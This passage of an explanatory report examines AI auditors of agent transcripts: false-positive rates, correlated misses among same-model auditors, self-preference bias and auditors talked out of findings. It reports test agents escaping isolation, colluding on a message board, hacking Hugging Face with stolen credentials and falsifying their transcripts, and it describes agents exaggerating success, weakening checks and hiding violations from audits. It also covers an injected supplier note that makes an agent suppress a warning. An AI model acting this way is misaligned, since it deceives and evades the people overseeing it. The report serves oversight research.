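Only 7.4% of the flags, or about one in 13, are real. In general, if a share p of transcripts contain violations, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The same auditor would look excellent in a test where half the transcripts contained violations, because 94% of its flags would be correct. With 500 violations in 100,000 transcripts, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4% for half its flags to be correct.

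Shenoy and colleagues made a similar calculation for their human auditors. If 1% of transcripts contained sabotage and the auditors flagged every transcript they rated at least 50% likely to contain it, about 1.6% of the flags would be correct. OpenTools reports a lower ratio of false alarms to correct flags from Hall and Thompson's study, 3,000 to 2,000. An auditor that detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean transcripts would produce that ratio if 4% of transcripts contained violations.

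METR found many of the cases in its collection by searching for suspicious words and unusual scores, and it warns that their frequency is not a meaningful base rate for violations. For evidence closer to ordinary use, Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky things that agents had done for users "in the wild". Trying harder to catch every real problem left them with more false alarms to sort through. They concluded that the models they tested do not look practical when catching nearly every violation is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common violations are.

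### Why counting violations is easier than finding them

Both conclusions can hold because an estimate of the total does not require a correct verdict on each transcript. If q is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, then q = pd + (1 − p)f, and therefore

p = (q − f) / (d − f).

In the example, q is 5.375%, which gives p = 0.375 / 75 = 0.5%, or 500 violations. The calculation gives the right total even though most of the flags are wrong. It does not show which transcripts contain the violations, and 100 of the violations are in transcripts the auditor cleared.

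When violations are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate changes the formula's estimate a lot. If an auditor flagged 5% of METR's 1,014 reviewed innocent transcripts, the margin of error on that rate would be about 1.3 percentage points. Within that margin, the 5,375 flags in the example could mean no violations or more than 2,000.

It is safer to have people check a random sample of the flags. If they checked 400, they would expect to find about 30 real violations. That rate implies about 400 real violations among all the flags. Dividing by the 80% detection rate gives an estimated total of 500 across all 100,000 transcripts, with a margin of error of about 170. A random sample of 400 from all the transcripts would contain only about two violations, too few for a useful estimate. The AI auditor therefore saves people a lot of work here, provided that the detection rate is right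 and the people can recognise a violation.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an AI judge in this way to read 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for Transluce, a group that builds tools for studying agents. The judge looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work without permission. It found severe cases of each behaviour in just under 2% of sessions in a public dataset, but almost none in Transluce's own sessions.

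The second figure is some evidence that the judge doesn't often accuse innocent agents, since a judge that did would probably have accused some of Transluce's agents too. Zhang had tried in particular to avoid false positives among the severe cases. Because the definition is strict, the 2% leaves out milder misconduct and may also miss some severe cases.

A prevalence estimate could help companies decide which partners to trust or whether a new version of an agent behaves worse than the last. It would be little use to the passenger with the €640 ticket, who needs a correct verdict on one booking. But people mostly complain when something has gone wrong, so the share of real violations should be much higher among disputed bookings than among all bookings. A flag on a disputed booking would therefore be more likely to be correct.

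### How flags congest human review

Someone has to check the flags before a company faces a penalty. At the 90 minutes per flag that Shenoy and colleagues allowed, checking all 5,375 would take about 8,060 hours, or a year's work for four people.

Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model what happens to enforcement under these conditions. A regulator first chooses how much to invest in detection. A firm then decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes it, the firm can either stop or pay to redesign the violation, so that the regulator has to detect it all over again. When there is a limit on penalties, the model has three stable outcomes:

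- The firm complies from the start.
- The firm does harm until the regulator recognises it, then stops.
- The firm redesigns the violation each time, and the harm continues.

AI monitoring can lead the firm to stop once the regulator recognises the harm, instead of redesigning endlessly, but only if investment in monitoring passes a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator detects more violations and does more work, but total harm may not fall. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper.

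When human reviewers are scarce, an auditor's false-positive rate matters as much as its detection rate. If reviewers could check only 1,000 randomly chosen flags from the 100,000 transcripts, they would find about 74 violations with the original auditor. Raising its detection rate from 80% to 90% would increase that to about 83, while halving its false-positive rate to 2.5% would increase it to about 139.

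Jin and colleagues write about regulators and firms, but an agent's operator could similarly evade detection by rewording the agent's instructions whenever an auditor learned to recognise a violation.

A second AI auditor could cut false alarms by checking the first one's flags. If both had the rates in the example and made independent mistakes, about 249 false alarms and 320 correct flags would remain, but the second auditor would dismiss another 80 violations that the first had caught. Two auditors built on the same model are unlikely to make independent mistakes, however.

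### The METR and Redwood investigation

The largest field test so far is the investigation of the July 2026 hacking incident. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records, on terms they had agreed with the company.

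Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the amount of text in the roughly 1,300 transcripts to 10,000 novels. Each investigator would have had to read the equivalent of more than 500 novels a day to finish in six days.

The investigators instead used agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find patterns and pick out a few passages for people to inspect. These agents often managed teams of other agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. At first, the model's safeguards against hacking hindered the work, much as refusals did for Hall and Thompson. OpenAI then gave the investigators access without those filters, which METR describes as crucial.

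The analysts wrote well over 1,000 pages, which gave the investigators a second large body of text to read. The analysts often wrote in a way that was hard to understand and didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check samples by hand, but passages from the transcripts made little sense out of context, and they ended up taking much of the analysis on trust.

The investigators know that some of the AI agents' analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Better prompts helped a little, but METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It expects that there are other errors it has not found.

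The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose records they read. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which Albergotti points out was the message board where the agents were plotting.

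This kind of error is more worrying than a missed detail because it pushes many verdicts in the same direction and, in this case, a second opinion made it worse. METR fears that its anecdotes are too charitable about the agents' reasoning, or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. An auditor in a commercial dispute could make the same error, since the agency's transcript would include its agent's own explanation of why each step was reasonable.

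The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The other agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. The investigators did not notice any analyst lying, but they are not confident that they would have. They also worried that reading about agents colluding might make the analysts more inclined to collude. In a human investigation, using a participant as an analyst would be a clear conflict of interest, although each analyst here was a separate run of the model that had played no part in the attack.

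Agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The AI search that produced this count missed several other cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. METR cannot rule out subtler falsification, but thinks it would have seen some intermediate attempts if agents had hidden large parts of what they did. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity.

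To check whether their collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Estimates of what the agents wanted were much less stable and deserve less trust. A strict AI search found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%.

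The incident also suggests that auditors will face harder cases as agents learn to expect audits. The agents were trying to deceive an automated check that they thought would read their transcripts, though OpenAI was not running one. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, show in an economic model that when auditing is stronger, the violations that still occur are better hidden. Detection rates measured on agents that were not trying to hide may therefore be too optimistic. In the model, even rare audits can deter every type of agent, but only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents can't learn in advance which runs will be audited.

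METR says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, semi-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation", and METR considers its conclusions less certain than those about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

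## Why auditors built on the same model miss the same faults

If ten auditors each miss a tenth of the faults in a set of records, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss a given fault is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A company can start ten copies of an auditing agent in seconds, but copies built on the same model tend to miss the same faults, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

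The calculation fails if the auditors make the same mistakes for the same reason. Suppose the user in the flight case had written "I'd rather not go past two hundred", and the agency's agent took this as a preference rather than a limit. If all ten auditors ran on the same model as the agent, they would probably read the sentence the same way and report no violation.

### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

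Let p be the share of faults that each of two reviewers misses. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same faults. Then

Pr(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes, which equals the correlation multiplied by p(1 − p), the variance of an event that happens with probability p.

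If each reviewer misses 10% of faults (p = 0.10) and the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.4375, both miss 4.9% of faults, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The second reviewer then catches only about half of what the first missed, instead of 90%. The first reviewer can also be the audited agent itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula this way because a fault reaches the auditor only if the audited agent failed to catch it.

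Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how far ρ depends on the choice of models. On one set of test questions, repeated runs of a single model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy had an average of 0.42. If those values held for auditors that each miss 10% of faults, the results would be:

| Reviewers | ρ | Faults both miss | Share of the first one's misses that the second catches |
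|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| Different models | 0.42 | 4.8% | 52% |
| Repeated runs of one model | 0.80 | 8.2% | 18% |
| Identical mistakes | 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Chen's questions had answers that a program could check, and audits often do not, so the two middle rows are only a rough guide.

### Nine judges worth about two

For larger groups, a formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent reviewers whose average verdict would be as steady as that of n correlated ones:

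effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.80, nine copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.2 independent reviewers. Adding more copies can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

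A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently. On two similar tasks, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it looked. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and they were wrong about 29 of them. If the models' errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected a unanimous answer to be wrong about once in 5,000 cases.

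Ambiguity in the sentences does not seem to fully explain why the models made the same errors. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456. Keeping only the best model from each family did not help either, and left seven judges worth 1.93 votes.

Kohli's tasks were short classifications, and nobody has shown that auditors reading long transcripts would have the same correlation. The "two votes" figure also describes how steady the average verdict is. It does not establish how many faults a panel would miss, which matters most in an audit.

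### A floor that more auditors cannot lower

Ghanem and Al-Bander try to get from correlation to missed faults with a *common-shock model*, which they borrow from reliability engineering. An auditor and an auditee may share several components, such as a language model, a set of tools or a hosting service. Each shared component c has some probability γ_c of causing a common-mode miss, in which every reviewer that depends on it fails together. The probability that at least one component does so is

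γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)(1 − γ₃)…

If no common-mode miss occurs, each reviewer still misses the fault independently with probability q. One reviewer's total miss rate is therefore p = γ + (1 − γ)q, and the chance that a fault escapes k reviewers is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the escape rate can never fall below γ.

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate this floor from Kohli's result. If nine judges are worth only two independent ones, the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.4375. With a miss rate of p = 0.10 per reviewer, the model gives q = 0.056 and γ = 0.046, so about 4.6% of faults would escape a panel of any size. These faults would account for 46% of each reviewer's misses. For electronic systems of deliberately different design, the expected share of failures with a common cause is between 0.5% and 5% under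 IEC 61508, an international safety standard.

The 4.6% floor comes from judges of seven different model families, so the floor for copies of one model should be higher. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of misses are common-mode when the auditor belongs to the auditee's model family, which means 9.0% of faults escape however many same-family auditors are added. Under their assumptions, one auditor from another vendor catches more faults than any number of same-family auditors, because only 4.9% of faults escape both it and the auditee. Nobody has measured the 90% figure for audits.

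Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, objected that a correlation between pairs of reviewers does not establish that there is a floor at all. Suppose that no component ever causes a common failure, but some faults are harder to spot than others. Each fault then has its own probability of being missed, and reviewers miss the hard ones together. Toeda's version of this model has the same average miss rate and the same correlation between pairs as the common-shock model, yet the two diverge as soon as a third reviewer joins:

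| Reviewers | Escape rate, common shock | Escape rate, varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

In the right-hand column, adding reviewers keeps helping, but nine do only about as well as two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and now call 4.6% the highest floor that the pairwise data allow. The true floor could be as low as zero. Measuring it would require tests with at least three reviewers, and probably more, because a model with a 1% floor gives 3.33% at three reviewers, hardly different from the 3.20% with no floor.

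Chen's results come closest to such a test. Chen proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together, then counts those failures directly. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Estimates based on pairwise correlations were only about 2%. This favours some kind of floor on shared failures, though 17 is a small number, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

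The question format affected how often all the models failed together. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions and had the models write their own answers, there were ten that every model got wrong. An auditor who must say what went wrong in a transcript also has no list of options, so the second result seems more relevant to audits.

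### Programs written separately also fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. For critical systems, they sometimes had separate teams each write a version of the same program, then compared the outputs, assuming that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

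Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180. These students shared no code, but they found the same part of the geometry difficult, which is how Toeda explains correlated misses. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application, and that extra versions could still be useful even if less reliable than the theory predicted.

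Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding tools and 23 models to write the same program in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

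Changing the tool made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different tools.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But much of that gain is due to one program with 10,469 failures, without which the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting was good at removing one bad program's unusual errors but much less useful against errors that many programs shared.

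### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of shared errors among language models, covers more than 350 models. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Companies that each choose the best available auditor may therefore end up with auditors that miss many of the same faults.

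*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which model was right.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closest to measuring the benefit of using a second vendor. They had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. Besides using the models' written answers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity.

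With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell much less, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some of the less accurate models were the only ones from their family in the study and so appeared only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those models out, the second type showed no difference between same-family and mixed pairs.

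The gain was so small because about half of the overlap came from the term in the joint-miss formula that depends only on the two models' accuracy. Lower correlation does not reduce that term. The share of false claims that both models accepted varied far more between individual pairs than between the averages, ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A company choosing a second auditor would do better to test the actual pair than to rely on the vendors' names.

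Such a test normally requires people to supply the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without those answers, by asking both models about two statements of which exactly one is true. In the flight case, these could be "the agency passed on the price limit" and "the agency did not pass on the price limit". If both auditors accept both statements, they share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true.

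On the models' written answers, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot detect a mistake that both models make consistently. For example, two auditors that both read "I'd rather not go past two hundred" as a preference would give the same coherent, wrong answer.

### Going easy on familiar work

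An auditor can also be too lenient without favouring anyone, because it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company.

On top of this, many models show *self-preference*, which means they rate their own work, or that of closely related models, more highly than other judges do. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 found it in different kinds of work:

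- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer.
- *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested how agents handled customer complaints, which is close to the flight dispute. Each of the four judges gave its largest advantage to its own model family, with GPT-5 showing the weakest effect.
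- *GAUGE* (2026) compared an Anthropic judge with an OpenAI judge on agents' transcripts. The Anthropic judge was the more generous of the two, and by 0.75 points more for Claude agents than for others, on a seven-point scale.

The two judges in *GAUGE* still ranked the agents in much the same order, so self-preference of this size might do little harm when a company chooses between agents. It could matter more in a dispute, where the auditor has to decide whether one agent's conduct was acceptable.

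Removing the model's name from the records doesn't solve the problem. In the medical study, telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. Without the name, a judge may still recognise the style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias for outputs that the judge identified as its own, particularly on a programming test. Detailed marking criteria did not remove the bias either.

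Some of the measured bias may not be favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that a simple comparison can confuse bias with quality, since a good model's answers may deserve high marks from its relatives. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that on a hard question, a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. The paper therefore compares how often this happens with how often the judge chooses an equally poor answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as self-preference. In an audit, the distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for assessing the harm, because the fault goes unreported either way.

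*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that AI monitors were more lenient towards an action when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect seemed stronger for poor actions, which are the ones an auditor most needs to catch, and letting the monitors reason more did not consistently reduce it. An organisation can easily avoid this problem by starting the auditor in a new session and presenting the transcript as another agent's work, though this would not change how the model reads an ambiguous sentence.

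### What a different vendor buys

Switching to another vendor's model is still worthwhile if the new auditor is about as accurate as the old one. On Chen's figures, the share of faults that both auditors miss would fall from 8.2% to 4.8%. In a direct comparison, three different models of similar quality beat three runs of the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. Another vendor's auditor is also less likely to favour the auditee's style of work or to share quirks specific to the auditee's model family.

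A less accurate auditor can cancel out the benefit. If two reviewers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

Pr(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the original auditor misses 10% of faults and the new one misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.42. Together they miss 8.8%, slightly more than two copies of the original would. Poor auditors do even more harm under majority voting, because they can outvote a good one. When Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models on a hard set of questions, the majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. Accepting a flag from any single auditor avoids this, but reviewers then have to deal with every auditor's false alarms.

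Models sold under different brand names may be the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but knew of no public statement linking the two. Even auditors built on different models may miss the same faults if they read the records through the same software, for example because it cuts off long messages.

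The remaining faults are hard for every model. Using more vendors does little to catch them, as the mathematics problems that all 67 models failed suggest. Gorbett and colleagues found that the best way to detect errors shared by two weaker readers was to use a more accurate one. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend fixed rules for the most important checks, because ordinary code does not rely on a language model that the auditee might also use. In the flight case, a rule that compares the price limit in each record would catch a missing €200 every time. But if the user's own agent had read "I'd rather not go past two hundred" as a preference and left the limit field empty, the rule would not detect the error.

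## How an auditing agent can be persuaded, rewarded or recruited into a false verdict

An auditing agent can find the exact line in the record where the €200 limit disappeared and still report that the agency complied. A more accurate model would not help, because the auditor has already understood the record. It may report falsely because the agency persuaded it, or because whoever runs the auditor gains from a favourable report.

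### Talking an auditor out of a finding

Auditors usually let the auditee respond before they finalise a finding, since some findings are wrong. Rohit Krishnan's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), on the blog Strange Loop Canon, tested what AI auditors do with these responses.

Krishnan's 150 cases covered purchasing decisions, exceptions to access rules, and model cards, in which developers disclose a model's strengths and weaknesses. In every case, an AI agent defended a decision that the evidence only partly supported. A second agent audited the decision and privately recorded a first verdict. In most cases the first agent then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict. Krishnan counted the auditor as persuaded if it first found the decision suspicious or noncompliant, received no genuinely new evidence, and then called the decision compliant, with or without caveats.

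In the model-card example, a model had passed its overall test but done worse on support for small businesses. The policy treated such weaknesses as a problem unless the developer had disclosed them or had an approved fix. The auditor noticed the gap, and the auditee conceded it but argued that certification was reasonable if the developer disclosed the weakness and left the rest to later testing. Replies without new evidence changed the verdict to compliant about 12% of the time. Krishnan calls this "caveat laundering", because a missing requirement becomes a caveat, which is then treated as permission.

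Krishnan also tried reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or polish in place of evidence. The rate fell to 4%. All the remaining failures were in model-card cases, especially those where the auditee could read the auditor's full reasoning and address its reply to the unresolved question. Hiding that reasoning would make it harder to persuade the auditor, but also harder for an honest auditee to correct a mistake.

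The experiment is small. In the 25 cases where the auditee could not reply, the auditor never wrongly cleared it. If the true rate of wrong clearances without a reply were also 12%, the auditor would get all 25 right about 4% of the time (0.88²⁵), so the replies probably did make a difference. The benefit of the reminder is less certain. At most 125 cases included a reply, and if half of those had the reminder, the fall from 12% to 4% would mean two or three wrong verdicts instead of seven or eight.

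Krishnan suggests a rule to prevent such reversals. If the auditor first objects that a requirement lacks support, it may switch to "compliant" only if the auditee supplies admissible evidence for it, or the auditor explicitly drops it and explains why.

In the flight case, the rule would work well against an agency that only described its mistake in kinder terms, because the agency would have to produce a request to the airline that contained the limit. But suppose the auditor had misread the agency's record, and the €200 was what the user had paid for an earlier trip. The agency could point this out without new evidence, and the rule would force the auditor to stand by a false accusation. Krishnan raises much the same objection himself. He writes that sound reasoning can matter without new evidence, and that a fresh analysis of the same facts may or may not count as evidence. He also thinks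 that such a strict rule loses many of the benefits of an AI auditor, because whoever writes the rule would have to foresee everything that might come up.

His experiment cannot show how often the rule would do harm. He built every case with insufficient evidence, so every reversal was an error and a ban on reversals could only improve the score. A fair test would include cases where the auditor's first objection was mistaken. For now, the rule looks more useful for deciding which verdicts need a second review than for deciding the verdicts.

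Even an auditee with no right of reply can influence an auditor through the records. In a purchasing example from Ghanem and Al-Bander, a supplier's note contains instructions that make the company's agent suppress a warning. An auditing agent that reads the same note might obey it too. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend an auditor that uses another vendor's model, so that the note has to fool two models. They treat the two models' failures as nearly independent, which seems optimistic given how often different vendors' models make the same mistakes. The fixed rules they also recommend are safer, because code that only matches invoices to orders and deliveries never acts on the note.

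An auditor sometimes refuses to give a verdict. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a test of auditing methods in which an audit model refused to judge 14 unsafe runs but only one safe run. A company should therefore investigate any run that an auditor refuses to judge. If refusals counted as passes, an agent could escape scrutiny by filling its transcript with alarming text to trigger a refusal.

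### When the auditee chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects verdicts comes from human auditors. In Gujarat, India, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on an experiment that changed this arrangement.

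The existing rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that auditors sometimes skipped them.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. A random half of them joined a new system with four changes:

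- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated some of the readings on unannounced visits. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

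Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6%. Pollution at the plants in the new system also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues found the same result within these firms, which reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose or pay them. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. A group of companies that copied only the random assignment might see a much smaller effect.

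The company that runs an AI auditor has a fee to lose, even though the agent itself does not, and the company chooses the agent's model, instructions and threshold for flagging a problem. Auditees could also shop around for a lenient auditor more easily than the factories did. A booking agency could try ten auditing agents on its own records in an afternoon and hire the one that found the fewest problems.

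### More audits and better-hidden violations

Random checks were part of the Gujarat reform. Gans and Holden ask how often an auditor needs to make them when the auditee is an AI agent that can hide what it did. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and decides how much effort to put into hiding it. The provider (the company that sets the agent's goals) chooses how often to audit and how large the penalties are.

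Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gains 10 points from a violation and loses 100 if an audit finds it. An audit finds an unhidden violation 90% of the time. The agent can reduce the chance of detection to 20% by spending 4 points on hiding the violation.

| Share of runs audited | Expected gain from an open violation | Expected gain from a hidden one | Agent's best choice | Chance of detection |
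|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 5 | Open violation | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 4 | Hidden violation | 2% |
| 20% | −8 | 2 | Hidden violation | 4% |
| 35% | −21.5 | −1 | Comply | None |

Doubling the audit rate from 5% to 10% more than halves the chance of detection, because the agent starts to hide what it does. The same increase may also deter other agents that have less to gain from a violation. A company that tracks only the number of violations it catches cannot tell whether agents are hiding violations or committing fewer of them.

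To deter the agent, the audit rate must reach

(g − k) / (d × S)

for every available way of hiding, where g is the gain from the violation, k the cost of hiding it, d the chance that an audit then finds it, and S the penalty. For the hidden violation above, this is 6 / (0.2 × 100), or 30%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points cuts the necessary audit rate to 3%. Rare random audits can therefore be enough, but Gans and Holden show that this depends on three conditions:

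- Evidence of the violation must survive the agent's attempts to hide it. If the agent could erase every trace for 8 points, it would come out 2 points ahead at any audit rate and with any penalty.
- The agent must be unable to learn in advance which runs the auditor will check. If it could find out for 1 point, it would violate only in unchecked runs. The auditor would have to check 90% of runs to make this unprofitable, however large the penalty.
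- The penalty must be able to exceed the reward for the task. If the agent could lose only the 10 points it gained, the formula would give an audit rate of 300%, so even checking every run would not deter it.

Gans and Holden use these conditions to explain the July hacking incident. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but the penalty was too small. No OpenAI model had solved most of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board, and an honest failure earned nothing, so disqualification could take away only credit that the agents were not going to earn honestly. OpenAI had also fixed the grading method in advance, which gave the agents a reason to study it.

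Rewarding the agent for stopping would have helped. In the invented example, 3 points for admitting that a task is impossible would reduce the gain from a violation to 7, less than the 8 points the agent would give up to erase the evidence. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which describes how penalties shape an agent during training. After a penalty was introduced, honest work became the norm on tasks the agent could solve, and concealed cheating became the norm on those it could not. Truthful reports of unsolvable tasks became the norm only when the reward for them was high enough.

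*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), an experiment on actual language models, casts some doubt on rare audits. It compared audit policies with the same expected fine during training, and frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. One plausible reason is that a model learns from the penalties it receives, so it learns little from rare ones. The experiment also compared random audits with audits of answers on which two automated scores strongly disagreed. The targeted audits were no more efficient, and slightly more answers than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit, much like the factory readings in Gujarat. The estimated excess was 3.7%, and the margin of error around that estimate extended almost to zero.

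The selection also has to be random, and language models are bad at choosing randomly. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested four models by telling them to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, to human review. The models selected none of the 384 requests that had no identifying numbers. With numbered requests, they made 78 selections in 2,304 answers, and every one followed a simple rule, such as choosing request numbers divisible by 100. A sender who knew the rule and could choose the numbers could avoid review. Using a conventional random-number generator after the agent has acted avoids this problem.

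Gans and Holden's model fits a company that audits its own agents better than companies that audit each other. In the model, the provider can write any penalty into its agent's goals, although Gans and Holden warn that a written penalty may not change what the agent does. An airline that audits a booking agency cannot control the goals of the agency's agent. It can only fine the agency, and only as much as the contract allows and the agency can pay. Audits between companies therefore probably have to be more frequent, and records that the agency cannot erase matter even more.

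### Why two companies may go easy on each other

When two companies audit each other, each can punish the other for a bad report. Suppose the agency's agent and the airline's agent have each made a mistake that would cost their owner €10,000 if the other company reported it. Investigating and reporting a mistake costs €1,000 in time. In thousands of euros, the results are:

| | Airline reports the agency | Airline stays silent |
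|---|---|---|
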